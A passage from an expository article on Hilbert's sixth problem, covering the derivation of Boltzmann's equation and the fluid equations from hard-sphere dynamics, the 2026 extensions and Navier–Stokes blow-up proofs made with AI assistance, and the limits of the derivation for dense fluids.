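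The best published evidence that experts have understood the proof is the account by Bodineau, Gallagher, Laure Saint-Raymond and Sergio Simonella, written for the Bourbaki seminar, a Paris series in which mathematicians explain important work by others. All four had worked on the same problem for years using other methods, so they had the knowledge and a motive to find a gap. They call the paper "a crucial advance" and single out its treatment of recollisions as the main achievement. They are more reserved about the theorem for the periodic box, which they discuss briefly as a recent preprint. Outside scrutiny of that theorem therefore seems to have been lighter, though it shares most of its proof with the open-space theorem.

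In July 2026 Deng received the Fields Medal. The International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026) cites "the rigorous derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics for rarefied gases", along with his work on wave kinetic equations and on random solutions of Schrödinger equations. The citation mentions neither Hilbert nor the equations of fluids.

### Extensions in 2026

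Real molecules are not hard balls. In 2024, Deng, Hani and Ma described deriving the equation for smooth short-range forces as a problem now within reach, and two solutions followed in the autumn of 2026.

Deng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, treat particles that repel each other when they come closer than ε. They assume that the repulsion grows without bound as two particles approach the same point, along with some technical conditions. As in the short-time proofs for soft particles, a third particle may interfere with a collision. Nobody has a limit on the number of collisions for these particles like that of Burago, Ferleger and Kononenko, even in open space. When a few particles interact too many times in a layer, Deng, Jiang and Wu treat the episode as a single atom, recording how it begins and ends and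 ignoring what happens in between. The beginning and the end each contain a cycle, which already makes the episode improbable enough. Their theorem has the same form as the one for hard spheres, with an error of at most a power of ε, in any dimension of two or more.

The AI company OpenAI had released a preprint on a similar problem on 6 October 2026, shortly before Deng, Jiang and Wu finished. As they describe it, OpenAI's theorem allows forces that attract as well as repel, as long as they are stable, meaning roughly that the particles cannot release unlimited energy by clumping together. Forces between real molecules do both, so the theorem is more realistic in this respect. It covers less in other respects, because it holds only in three dimensions and for a fixed number of particles at a time, and it gives no rate at which the error shrinks. The proof keeps the long-time strategy of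 layers, but it follows whole groups of interacting particles over very short time steps and controls them by their energy, instead of using molecules and a cutting algorithm. This different approach to the hardest part of the argument also lends some support to the strategy that the two proofs share. Deng, Jiang and Wu state that their work is independent of OpenAI's.

*A Periodic Long-Time Boltzmann–Grad Limit in Every Fixed Dimension d≥4* (2026) addresses the periodic box in the dimensions that Deng, Hani and Ma left out. Its author reports using large-language-model tools and reviewing their output, and takes full responsibility for the proofs.

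Bodineau and colleagues describe the problem as fully open for forces of infinite range. They ask whether one could again assume a smooth solution and use it to control the particles, as Deng, Hani and Ma did for hard spheres.

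## From the Boltzmann equation to the equations of fluids

Hilbert asked for the laws of motion of continua, but Boltzmann's equation is not yet one of them, because f still gives the number of particles at each velocity. To derive the equations of fluids from it, mathematicians let the collision rate α grow without bound, a step called the hydrodynamic limit. In 2025, Deng, Hani and Ma combined this step with their own derivation of Boltzmann's equation. Their result holds only while the fluid's motion stays smooth. In the autumn of 2026, proofs made with AI established that initially smooth motion in three dimensions can stop being smooth.

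### Averages over velocity

In formulas, the averages of f that give the fluid's density ρ, mean velocity u and temperature T are

ρ = ∫ f dv,  ρu = ∫ v f dv,  dρT = ∫ |v − u|² f dv

Here d is the number of dimensions, in units that make a particle's mass and Boltzmann's constant equal to 1. To find how these averages change, multiply Boltzmann's equation by 1, by v and by ½|v|², and integrate over all velocities. The collision side drops out each time, because a collision changes neither the number of balls nor their total momentum and energy. This leaves

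∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0

∂(ρu)/∂t + ∇·(ρ u⊗u + P) = 0

∂E/∂t + ∇·(E u + P u + q) = 0

The energy density E is ½ρ(dT + |u|²), and u⊗u is the matrix of products of the components of u. The disordered part of the motion carries momentum P and heat q across a surface.

These three equations hold for every solution of Boltzmann's equation, but they can't be solved on their own because P and q depend on all of f. Adding an equation for P introduces a higher-order average, much as the equation for each density in the BBGKY hierarchy involves the next density.

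A high collision rate breaks the chain. Dividing Boltzmann's equation by α makes its left side tend to zero, so the collision integral must tend to zero too. As in the H-theorem, collisions must then preserve the sum of log f for the two balls. Since they preserve only number, momentum and energy, log f must be a constant plus a multiple of |v|² plus a term proportional to v. That makes f a bell curve,

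M = ρ/(2πT)^(d/2) × e^(−|v−u|²/2T)

called a local Maxwellian because ρ, u and T may vary from place to place. A bell curve is the same in every direction around u. P is therefore an equal pressure p = ρT in all directions, and q is zero, because fast balls carry as much energy one way as the other. The three equations become the compressible Euler equations:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0

∂(ρu)/∂t + ∇·(ρ u⊗u) + ∇p = 0

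∂E/∂t + ∇·((E + p)u) = 0

The law p = ρT, an extra axiom in a theory that starts from continua, follows here from the motion of the balls. So does the speed of sound, √(5T/3) in three dimensions. For argon at 20 °C this gives about 319 metres a second, close to the measured value. For air it gives 374 instead of the measured 343, because air molecules, unlike the balls, also store energy by rotating.

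### Two expansions

Hilbert himself worked on the hydrodynamic limit in 1912. He wrote f as a series in powers of 1/α,

f = F₀ + F₁/α + F₂/α² + …

and put it into Boltzmann's equation. The terms of highest order require F₀ to be a local Maxwellian. Those of the next order give

∂F₀/∂t + v·∇F₀ = L F₁

where L accounts for collisions between balls from F₀ and balls from F₁. These collisions also preserve number, momentum and energy, so the right side gives zero when multiplied by 1, v or ½|v|² and integrated. The left side has to do the same, or no F₁ can exist, and this condition on F₀ is exactly the Euler equations. F₁ is then known except for small changes in density, velocity and temperature. The condition for F₂ to exist fixes those through a linear version of the Euler equations, and one can go on in this way to any order.

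A series like this need not converge, but Russel Caflisch proved in 1980 that its first few terms can approximate a true solution of Boltzmann's equation. If the series starts from a smooth solution of the Euler equations, the approximation holds for as long as the Euler solution remains smooth.

The fluid in Hilbert's expansion has no friction of its own, since friction appears only as a small correction to a frictionless flow. Sydney Chapman and David Enskog found a better arrangement around 1916. They kept the true density, velocity and temperature in the local Maxwellian and expanded the equations that these quantities obey. Stopping at the local Maxwellian gives the Euler equations again. The first correction, in three dimensions, gives

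P = p I − μ (∇u + (∇u)ᵀ − ⅔(∇·u) I),  q = −κ∇T

where I is the identity matrix. These are the compressible Navier–Stokes equations, with a viscosity μ and a heat conductivity κ that are both proportional to 1/α.

Viscosity arises because molecules carry momentum between layers of gas moving at different speeds. Suppose each layer moves to the right a little faster than the layer below it. Molecules wander between the layers, and each arrives with the momentum typical of the place where it last collided, about one mean free path away. The faster layer loses momentum to the slower one, which produces friction between them. The viscosity μ is about half the product of the density, the average molecular speed and the mean free path. Halving the density doubles the mean free path, so the viscosity of a dilute gas should not depend on its density. James Clerk Maxwell predicted this in 1860, to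 his own surprise, and experiments confirmed it.

### Where the next terms go wrong

One would expect further terms to make the equations more accurate. A small model of a gas from Gorban and Karlin helps to explain why they can do the opposite. Let p and u be small disturbances of pressure and velocity that vary only along x, and let σ be the part of P that is not ordinary pressure:

∂p/∂t = −(5/3) ∂u/∂x

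∂u/∂t = −∂p/∂x − ∂σ/∂x

∂σ/∂t = −(4/3) ∂u/∂x − σ/λ

The last term represents collisions, which wipe out σ in a time λ. In the model's units λ is also comparable to the mean free path. When λ is small, σ soon settles near −(4/3)λ ∂u/∂x. Putting this back into the third equation, again and again, produces the Chapman–Enskog series:

σ = −(4/3) ( λ ∂u/∂x + λ² ∂²p/∂x² + (λ³/3) ∂³u/∂x³ + … )

The first term is viscosity. The second is the Burnett term, after David Burnett, who worked out its counterpart for Boltzmann's equation in 1935, and the third is the super-Burnett term. Now take a sound wave and let k be 2π divided by its wavelength. With all three terms, the wave dies away at the rate

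(2/3) λk² (1 − λ²k²/3)

This is positive for long waves, as it should be, but negative for waves shorter than about 3.6λ. Those waves therefore grow, and shorter ones grow faster. Any disturbance, however faint, contains some very short waves, so under these equations it would grow without limit in a gas at rest.

In this model, the Burnett term alone causes no instability and changes only the speed of the waves. But Alexander Bobylev found in 1982 that for Boltzmann's equation, the instability already appears with the Burnett terms.

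This instability comes from cutting the series short and corresponds to nothing in the gas. In exact solutions of the model's three equations, every wave dies away, and for very short waves their decay rate levels off at 2/(9λ). Similarly, 1/(1 + x) is positive for every positive x, but the first two terms of its series, 1 − x, sum to a negative number once x exceeds 1.

Gorban and Karlin therefore summed the whole series, for this model and for several more elaborate ones, and did not recover the Navier–Stokes equations. In those equations, viscosity damps a wave at a rate that grows as k² without limit, while in their exact sums the damping always levels off. In some models, the slow changes of the fluid can't be separated at short wavelengths from the fast changes that collisions cause, and no exact equation for the fluid alone exists. They ask whether Boltzmann's equation contains an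 exact fluid equation ("sometimes"), whether that equation has the classical form ("not always"), and whether the gas comes to follow it ("possibly"). In 2013 they wrote that, for compressible flows, the answer to Hilbert's question "may turn out to be negative".

That conclusion needs some care because the sums describe a gas with a fixed mean free path and waves not much longer than it, whereas Hilbert asked about a limit. In the limit, a smooth flow contains hardly any such waves, and Caflisch's theorem applies. For smooth flows, Gorban and Karlin's results are best read as a warning about how far to trust the fluid equations in a thin gas, such as the air around a returning spacecraft.

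Marshall Slemrod, an American mathematician, used their sums to argue in 2013 that the gas may not obey the Euler equations in the limit after a shock forms. In the model, the Burnett term adds (2/5)λ²(∂p/∂x)² to the energy of the gas. A steep pressure gradient therefore adds energy, as the surface of a liquid does, and physicists call such a term capillarity. In a smooth flow it vanishes together with λ². In a shock wave, however, the pressure changes within a few mean free paths, so ∂p/∂x is about as large as 1/λ, and λ² and (∂p/∂x)² cancel. Slemrod argued that capillarity may therefore survive the limit. The Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow water behaves like this. As its counterpart of the capillarity term tends to zero, a steepening wave breaks up into ripples that become finer but do not die down.

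The comparison is imperfect because the Korteweg–de Vries equation has no friction, while in a gas, viscosity enters one order earlier than capillarity and damps the ripples. Shih-Hsien Yu proved in 2005 that in one dimension, solutions of Boltzmann's equation converge to an Euler flow with weak shocks, as long as the shocks do not meet. There seems to be no proof either way for strong shocks in three dimensions.

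### The two fluid theorems of 2025

Deng, Hani and Ma start from a smooth flow and work backward from it to the balls. They write δ for 1/α, which is comparable to the mean free path divided by the width of their periodic box.

Let (ρ, u, T) be any solution of the compressible Euler equations that is smooth up to some time t₁. The balls are placed at random, with the density given by the first seven terms of Hilbert's expansion at time zero, plus an optional small disturbance. As ε tends to zero first and then δ, the total difference between the density of a single ball and the local Maxwellian is at most a constant times δ at every time up to t₁.

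The theorem also covers the balls in a single run. For any smooth function ψ of position, the average of ψ(x_j)v_j over all N balls is close to the integral of ψρu over the box, with a probability that tends to 1. The corresponding averages for density and energy behave the same way. Apart from a cut-off that excludes extremely fast balls, these are the averages an instrument would measure.

The theorem for the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations concerns small disturbances of equilibrium. Let M₀ be the bell curve with density and temperature 1, and let the balls start with the density

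f⁰ = M₀ [ 1 + δ ( v·u₀ + ½(2 + d − |v|²) ρ₀ ) ]

apart from a much smaller remainder. The gas then has mean velocity δu₀ and density 1 + δρ₀. Its temperature is about 1 − δρ₀, so that warm places are thin and the pressure is nearly the same everywhere. Up to the time t₁/δ, the density keeps this form, with u₀ and ρ₀ replaced by u(δt, x) and ρ(δt, x). These functions solve

∂u/∂t + u·∇u = −∇p + μ₁Δu,  ∇·u = 0

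∂ρ/∂t + u·∇ρ = μ₂Δρ

with fixed positive numbers μ₁ and μ₂. The total error is at most a constant times δ^(3/2), which is small even compared with the disturbance.

The powers of δ follow from the time each effect takes. The fluid moves at a speed of about δ, so it crosses the box in a time of about 1/δ. Sound crosses in a time of about 1, so pressure differences have ample time to even out and the fluid hardly compresses. Viscosity is proportional to the mean free path, and hence to δ, so it also takes a time of about 1/δ to have a noticeable effect. The effects of motion and viscosity therefore remain comparable as δ shrinks.

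For a metre of air at normal pressure, δ is about 7 × 10⁻⁸. With u of ordinary size, the theorem describes a drift of about 24 micrometres a second, or two metres a day. Gorban and Karlin had called this regime "almost no flow at all". Formally, the theorem also covers a breeze, since u may be any fixed smooth solution, however large, but a larger u requires a smaller δ before the theorem applies.

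Neither theorem needs a separate assumption about Boltzmann's equation, because the smooth fluid flow guarantees that the equation has a well-behaved solution. This follows from Caflisch's result and its later extensions in the compressible case, and from a theorem of Isabelle Gallagher and Isabelle Tristani in the incompressible case. Deng, Hani and Ma use that solution to control the balls. However, the gas has to start very close to the form that the fluid equations require. The theorems establish that such a gas keeps this form, but they leave open the third of Gorban and Karlin's questions, whether a gas that starts far from this form will settle into it.

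### Taking the two limits together

A real gas has one ε and one δ, so one would like both to shrink together. Deng, Hani and Ma allow this if

max(1, 1/δ) × max(1, t₁/δ) ≪ √(log|log ε|)

which is the condition from the periodic box with 1/δ in place of the collision rate. If t₁ is 1, the left side is 1/δ². For a mean free path of a thousandth of the box, log|log ε| would have to be far greater than 10¹². The ratio of the box's width to a ball's diameter would then be a number so long that merely writing down how many digits it has would take over 400 billion digits. The coupled limit therefore hardly differs from taking ε to zero first and δ afterwards.

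The number of balls is about 1/(δεᵈ⁻¹), so they fill a share of the box proportional to ε/δ. If the order of the limits were reversed, δ would shrink while ε stayed fixed. The balls would then become too crowded to form a dilute gas, and Boltzmann's equation does not apply to dense fluids.

This scaling also explains why nobody could complete the derivation before 2024. Lanford's theorem holds for less than the mean free time, which is proportional to δ, so the period it covers shrinks to zero in the hydrodynamic limit. Proving the Euler theorem requires tracking each ball through about 1/δ collisions, and proving the Navier–Stokes theorem requires about 1/δ². Mathematicians had known how to get from Boltzmann's equation to smooth fluids since around 1980, but they could not derive Boltzmann's equation from particle dynamics over long enough times.

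### Solutions that are not smooth

Smooth solutions of the compressible Euler equations often last only a short time. In a sound wave the crests travel faster than the troughs, so a strong wave steepens until it becomes a shock, where the pressure jumps. The pressure has no derivative at the jump, so the equations in their usual form no longer make sense there.

Weak solutions avoid this problem. To define them, we multiply the equation by a smooth function that is zero outside some bounded region, integrate, and use integration by parts to move all the derivatives onto that function. The resulting equation makes sense even if u has jumps, and u is a weak solution if it satisfies this equation for every such function. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations have weak solutions for all time, starting from any flow of finite energy. He could not prove that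 they stay smooth, or that there is only one for each starting flow.

Claude Bardos, François Golse and David Levermore proposed in 1991 to derive Leray's solutions from the equally weak solutions of Boltzmann's equation that DiPerna and Lions had just found. Neither kind of solution assumes smoothness, so the derivation would hold for all time. It was difficult because so little is known about the DiPerna–Lions solutions. The main information comes from the H-theorem, which implies that if the gas starts within a distance of about δ from equilibrium, its entropy differs from the equilibrium value by about δ², and the difference never grows. It was not known whether the solutions conserve momentum locally. The derivation had to show that any failure of this conservation disappears in the limit, and that the velocity u does not oscillate so finely that the average of u·∇u differs from the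 value computed from the average of u.

Golse and Laure Saint-Raymond overcame these difficulties in 2004 for one class of collision rules, and in 2009 for others, including hard spheres. Gorban and Karlin call this part of Hilbert's problem "essentially resolved" in the limit of slow flow and short mean free path.

The derivation of Navier–Stokes through weak solutions starts from Boltzmann's equation and does not connect to the balls. Deng, Hani and Ma need a solution f of Boltzmann's equation that lies below a bell curve at every place and velocity, and the DiPerna–Lions solutions come with no such bound. The derivation through smooth solutions does start from the balls, but it may hold only for a finite time, whereas the one through weak solutions holds for all time.

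How much this matters depends on whether smooth flows stay smooth. In two dimensions, smooth solutions of the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations exist for all time, so the 2025 theorem applies up to any time. In three dimensions, the question was open until September 2026.

### A vortex that reaches infinite speed

The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer in 2000. Charles Fefferman's official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles the problem. Statement A is that when no outside force acts, every smooth starting flow in unbounded space that falls off far away leads to a smooth solution for all time. Statement C is that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force, no smooth solution of bounded energy lasts forever. B and D are the versions of A and C for a periodic box.

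On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof of C and D, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*. It is more than 160 pages long and came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem at once and found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version.

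The theorem is that for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region, that sets a fluid at rest in motion so that its maximum speed tends to infinity as t approaches 1. The total kinetic energy stays bounded.

Any flow whatever solves the Navier–Stokes equations with some force. One calculates

f = ∂u/∂t + u·∇u − νΔu + ∇p

where ν is the viscosity, and calls the result the force. (In this and the next subsection f stands for a force, not for a density of particles.) The hard part is to choose a flow whose speed becomes infinite while f and all its derivatives stay finite. The four terms on the right all grow without bound, so they have to cancel almost perfectly.

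OpenAI's flow is a vortex. Fluid spirals in towards an axis, spinning faster as it approaches, and leaves along the axis, upwards and downwards. If τ is the time remaining, the radius of the core is proportional to τ^(1/2) and its height to τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The speeds around and along the axis grow like τ^(−1/2−h). Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times narrower and the fluid a little more than ten times faster. The core's energy still tends to zero, because its volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows.

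The terms nearly cancel inside the core and far outside it, but not in the ring between, where the force needed would become infinite. OpenAI fills this ring with short bursts of waves. A very weak outside force starts each burst, and the waves then draw energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of the vortex until viscosity damps them. Their velocity averages to zero around the axis, but they still carry momentum outwards or inwards. Spin moves outwards when fluid spinning faster than its surroundings moves out, or when fluid spinning more slowly moves in. OpenAI chooses the waves so that this transport replaces the infinite force. Further corrections remove the remaining errors and leave a smooth force.

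Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren soon wrote a more readable account. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) constructs the vortex, and Part II adds the waves. Lei and Ren claim no original contribution and call OpenAI's work a major advance.

The idea of using a force came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Terence Tao (2026) explains that their method builds a solution in stages, each of which adds a small, rapidly varying wave to the existing flow. The flow amplifies the wave exponentially, but the wave barely affects the flow until shortly before the blow-up, when the wave becomes dominant and the next stage begins. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa obtained blow-ups this way, but adding up infinitely many stages gave forces that were not smooth.

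Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic removed this defect using several AI models. Half a day before OpenAI's release, they published blow-ups with smooth forces for three related systems, including the three-dimensional Euler equations for an incompressible fluid. Their paper *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing* treats another of the three, a frictionless fluid driven by differences in temperature, in which the temperature stays bounded while its gradient becomes infinite. OpenAI had begun its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours of their work, and it acknowledges their priority for the Euler equations with a force. Its agents also found a blow-up of the Euler equations without a force, which they used as a starting point for Navier–Stokes.

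### The problem as written and the problem as meant

Statements A and C could both be true, because a flow that blows up under an outside force does not show whether a flow without one can. Most experts had cared about A. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, they usually leave the force out of the equations because they assume it makes no difference to blow-up.

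Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that OpenAI had answered the Clay Institute's question but not the main one about the equations. Córdoba disagreed, pointing out that every fluid we know is subject to some force. Fefferman, who had written C into the problem, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that he was thrilled. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) was more careful, describing the problem as "apparently" settled and the evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried".

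Later papers clarified the role of the force. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) shows that if the fluid is already moving at the start, the force can be arbitrarily weak at every place and time. Near the point of blow-up, it also fades faster than any power of the distance to that point. The fluid therefore reaches infinite speed without a strong push from the force. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) prove that for a fluid initially at rest, an arbitrarily small change can turn any smooth force into one that causes blow-up, provided that the measure of the change gives little weight to fine detail.

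Even so, this kind of blow-up requires the force. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, consider any solution that has the same bounds on its average around the axis as OpenAI's and, like OpenAI's, is perfectly symmetric about the axis inside the core. They prove that such a solution stays finite if the force is zero or analytic. An analytic function is determined everywhere by its values in any small region. With an analytic force, the velocity at each moment before the supposed blow-up is also analytic. Since the velocity is symmetric in the core, it must then be symmetric everywhere, which rules out the waves in the ring. The second half of their proof shows that a symmetric flow within those bounds cannot blow up.

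The theorem excludes only force-free blow-ups with those two features, which is narrower than Howlett suggested in reporting it as proof that OpenAI's method could never solve the full problem. Two months later, on 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, had proved a different kind of blow-up for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations without any force, with a Lean version of the proof. With Matei Coiculescu, they had also written a readable proof of blow-up for the force-free Euler equations.

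Their Navier–Stokes proof starts with a computer search for a flow that repeats itself on ever smaller scales. After a certain time, the flow looks the same as before, but smaller and faster by the same fixed factor. The computer finds an approximate solution, and a rigorous estimate then proves that an exact solution lies close by. Tao had expected that this approach might work, and he thinks the paper still needs to be properly rewritten for human readers.

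After November, the main question still in dispute is who deserves the prize. OpenAI's proof and Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof both show that smooth flows can stop being smooth, but OpenAI's answers the question as the Clay Institute wrote it, while Alpöge and Buckmaster's answers the one most experts had in mind.

### What remains of the derivation after a blow-up

The September blow-up has no direct bearing on the theorem of Deng, Hani and Ma, because their balls move without an outside force. The November blow-up does, because it makes "as long as the smooth solution lasts" a real restriction in three dimensions. If a starting flow blows up at time t*, the theorem covers every earlier time but nothing from t* on. The theorem is set in a periodic box, so applying this argument to it first requires a force-free blow-up in such a box, which seems likely because the singularity occupies a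 tiny region. For the compressible Euler equations, the restriction already mattered because shocks end smooth solutions.

The speeds of the balls cannot blow up, because their total energy is fixed and no ball can have more than all of it. The description of the gas as a fluid does fail, at a scale that can be estimated. In a flow that repeats itself on smaller scales, speed grows in inverse proportion to size. In the units of the theorem, a swirl of size ℓ has a fluid velocity u of about 1/ℓ, and the gas in it moves at about δ/ℓ. Once ℓ has shrunk to the mean free path δ, the gas moves about as fast as its molecules. The fluid equations assume that the flow is slow compared with sound and changes little between one collision and the next, and both assumptions fail at this scale. In air this would happen in a swirl less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide.

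It is not known how the gas behaves after t*. Golse and Saint-Raymond's theorem still applies, so solutions of Boltzmann's equation continue to approach some Leray weak solution as δ shrinks. But several Leray solutions may start from the same flow. Dallas Albritton, Elia Brué and Maria Colombo constructed two that start from rest under the same force, though that force is not smooth. Nobody knows whether the gas would follow a particular one, or whether different values of δ would lead to different ones. Answering this from the motion of the balls would require a version of Deng, Hani and Ma's theorem that does not need a smooth solution of Boltzmann's equation. Their proof relies on a smooth solution in every time layer.

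## Liquids, dense gases and other matter the derivation does not cover

Even for smooth flows, the 2025 derivation covers only a gas whose molecules fill a vanishing share of the space. Water and highly compressed air obey fluid equations of the same form, but their pressure law and viscosity are different. Nobody has derived the equations for such matter from Newton's laws alone.

### Why the pressure is that of an ideal gas

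Pressure is the momentum that crosses a surface per unit of area and time. Some of it crosses with the particles that fly through. The rest crosses by force, when particles on opposite sides push or pull each other. In a collision of two hard balls, momentum jumps from one centre to the other, a distance ε, although neither ball need cross the surface. For hard balls in equilibrium in three dimensions, the two contributions add up to

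p = ρT (1 + 4φg)

Here φ is the fraction of the space that the balls fill, and g is the ratio of how often two balls touch to how often they would if their positions were independent. In a box of width 1, φ is (π/6)αε. In the Boltzmann–Grad limit, α stays fixed while ε tends to zero, so φ also tends to zero and only the ideal-gas law p = ρT remains. More realistic forces don't change this result. OpenAI's theorem of October 2026 allows molecules to attract each other, but in the limit they spend almost no time close enough to interact.

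The molecules in ordinary air fill about 0.07% of the space, so for hard balls of that size the correction is only about 0.3%. Water has 3.3 × 10²⁸ molecules per cubic metre, and at 20 °C the ideal-gas law would give it a pressure of about 1,300 atmospheres. The actual pressure in a glass of water is one atmosphere, because the attraction between the molecules cancels nearly all the rest. The formula √(5T/3) for the speed of sound also fails, giving 475 metres a second for water instead of about 1,480. A mean free path has no clear meaning in water, because every molecule is always touching its neighbours.

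The incompressible Navier–Stokes theorem describes a thin gas, not a liquid such as water. The gas hardly compresses only because it flows much more slowly than sound, while water resists compression because its molecules have almost no room to move closer. The gas's viscosity also rises with temperature, because faster molecules carry momentum faster, whereas water's viscosity falls when it is heated.

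### Gao's objections

Five weeks after the preprint appeared, the philosopher of science Shan Gao accepted its mathematics but objected to its physics in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (April 2025). He mainly argues that the fraction of space the particles fill goes to zero, so the result describes a rescaled gas, not a dense fluid.

If ε goes to zero first, the share of space filled by the balls falls to zero and stays there however large α then becomes. Raising the collision rate in this way brings the gas closer to a continuum without making it dense. To keep a fixed share of the space filled, α would have to grow like 1/ε, and the mean free path would then shrink to about the size of a ball.

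Gao also objects that Deng, Hani and Ma take the two limits one after the other, but this overlooks that their theorem allows both at once, as long as α grows extremely slowly. Taking them together makes little practical difference. Pulvirenti and Simonella (2026), in *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems*, describe the joint limit as "in essence the Boltzmann-Grad scaling" with slightly more collisions, and the share of space the particles fill still goes to zero. The order of the limits is therefore not a separate defect.

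He also expects molecular chaos to fail in a fluid because of recollisions. It does fail in a dense fluid, but in the theorem's setting Deng, Hani and Ma assume independence only at the start and prove that it approximately persists, even when each ball collides many times.

How serious these objections are depends on what Deng, Hani and Ma claimed. Their title names Hilbert's sixth problem without qualification, but in the abstract they say that they resolve it as it pertains to deriving the fluid equations "by way of Boltzmann's kinetic theory". Boltzmann's equation describes dilute gases, so the restriction to dilute gases is not a flaw in that claim. The claim is also compatible with Gao's conclusion that Hilbert's larger request remains open. In a later paper, Deng, Jiang and Wu write that the 2025 work "completed the Hilbert's sixth problem for the hard sphere case". That goes too far,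 because the theorem does not cover hard spheres that are packed closely together.

Deng, Hani and Ma do not seem to have answered Gao in print. Other specialists have made his main point independently and more precisely. Sergio Simonella, writing for an Italian mathematics website soon after the preprint appeared, distinguished two programmes within Hilbert's request. Harold Grad's was to derive Boltzmann's equation from particles, and Charles Morrey's, which is unsolved, was to derive the fluid equations directly from particles at any density. Simonella says Boltzmann's equation is used for gases with at most 10¹⁶ molecules per cubic centimetre, as in the upper atmosphere. Ordinary air has over a thousand times as many. The equation seems to be accurate at some higher densities too, but the limit is a reasonable guide to where it is needed, because the fluid equations usually suffice in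 denser air.

Most of these assessments combine praise with reservations. Pulvirenti and Simonella call the 2025 theorem a landmark and the first derivation of Euler's equations from particles in three dimensions, but they add that the route through Boltzmann's equation may be accurate only in very special physical regimes. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Yu Deng*, the citation for a research award to Deng and Hani, says that they and Ma solved "part of the problem" and calls the passage from microscopic to macroscopic laws "essentially unsolved". Kenig's tribute to Deng's Fields Medal, *On particles and waves* (2026), is warmer and describes the work simply as a long-time derivation of the fluid equations from colliding particles.

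### Enskog's equation for dense gases

David Enskog proposed an equation for denser gases of hard balls in 1922. Gao mentions it as a description that takes the size of the balls into account. Boltzmann's equation treats two colliding balls as if they were at the same place. Enskog put their centres a distance ε apart and multiplied the collision rate by the factor g, because balls that take up room leave less of it for the others and so collide more often. The bracket in Boltzmann's equation becomes

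g f(x, v′) f(x − εω, v₁′) − g f(x, v) f(x + εω, v₁)

with g taken at the point where the balls touch. The first change lets momentum jump across a surface in a collision, so Enskog's equation gives the full pressure p = ρT(1 + 4φg). When hard balls fill 49% of the space, just before they freeze into a crystal, that is about twelve times the ideal-gas pressure.

Mathematicians have proved that versions of Enskog's equation have solutions, but they have not derived it from moving balls at a fixed density. Enskog corrected for the positions of the balls but still assumed that the velocities of two balls about to collide are independent. This assumption becomes true in the Boltzmann–Grad limit, where recollisions disappear. When the balls fill a fixed fraction of the space, recollisions remain a fixed fraction of all collisions, so Enskog's equation does not become exact in any such limit.

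In computer simulations, the viscosity of hard balls near freezing is about twice the value Enskog's equation gives. Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright also found in simulations around 1970 that a ball's velocity in a dense fluid stays correlated with its earlier velocity for a surprisingly long time, which the equation does not predict. This happens because the ball pushes aside the balls ahead of it, and they flow round and push it from behind. The correlation decays like t^(−3/2) in three dimensions but only like 1/t in two. The integral of 1/t over all times is infinite, and physicists calculate viscosity from a similar integral. They therefore expect a dense two-dimensional fluid to have no fixed viscosity, in which case the usual Navier–Stokes equations would not be exactly right for it.

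### From particles straight to fluids

In 1955 Morrey proposed deriving the fluid equations directly from the particle dynamics, skipping the kinetic level in between. In Pulvirenti and Simonella's account, one views the fluid from further and further away, shrinking lengths and times by the same factor ε, and lets the number of particles grow like 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε², so that the fraction of the volume they fill stays constant.

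The first step in deriving equations for a fluid is exact. The number of particles, the momentum and the energy in a small region change only through what crosses its boundary. The next step is to express what crosses in terms of the density, velocity and temperature nearby. This is possible if the particles around each point are in equilibrium, with values of those quantities that vary slowly from place to place. Thermodynamics then gives the pressure of the material, and the result is Euler's equations with the right pressure law for water or for dense argon. *Morrey's Derivation of Hydrodynamics from Statistical Mechanics* (2026), a modern account of Morrey's work, includes a general version of this step, in which the particles' density, velocity and energy obey Euler's equations if the particles remain in such a local equilibrium.

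The difficulty is proving from Newton's laws that the particles reach local equilibrium and stay there. This requires knowing that density, momentum and energy are the only local quantities that collisions preserve. This resembles the ergodic problem for a gas in a box, but it concerns an infinite system and is harder. Bodineau, Gallagher, Saint-Raymond and Simonella describe the direct limit as far from being understood.

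Stefano Olla, Srinivasa Varadhan and Horng-Tzer Yau avoided this problem in 1993 by adding a little randomness. Their particles move by Newton's laws under fairly general forces, but nearby particles also exchange momentum at random, conserving their total momentum and energy. The noise is too weak to appear in the limiting equations. They proved that the density, momentum and energy follow Euler's equations for as long as the solution stays smooth.

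The proof compares two probability densities for all N particles at once: the true one, F, and a local equilibrium, G, built from the solution of Euler's equations. Let h be the average of log(F/G) per particle. It is zero if the two agree, and a small h forces the averages that matter for the fluid to agree closely. Olla, Varadhan and Yau showed that

dh/dt ≤ C h + (an error that vanishes as N grows)

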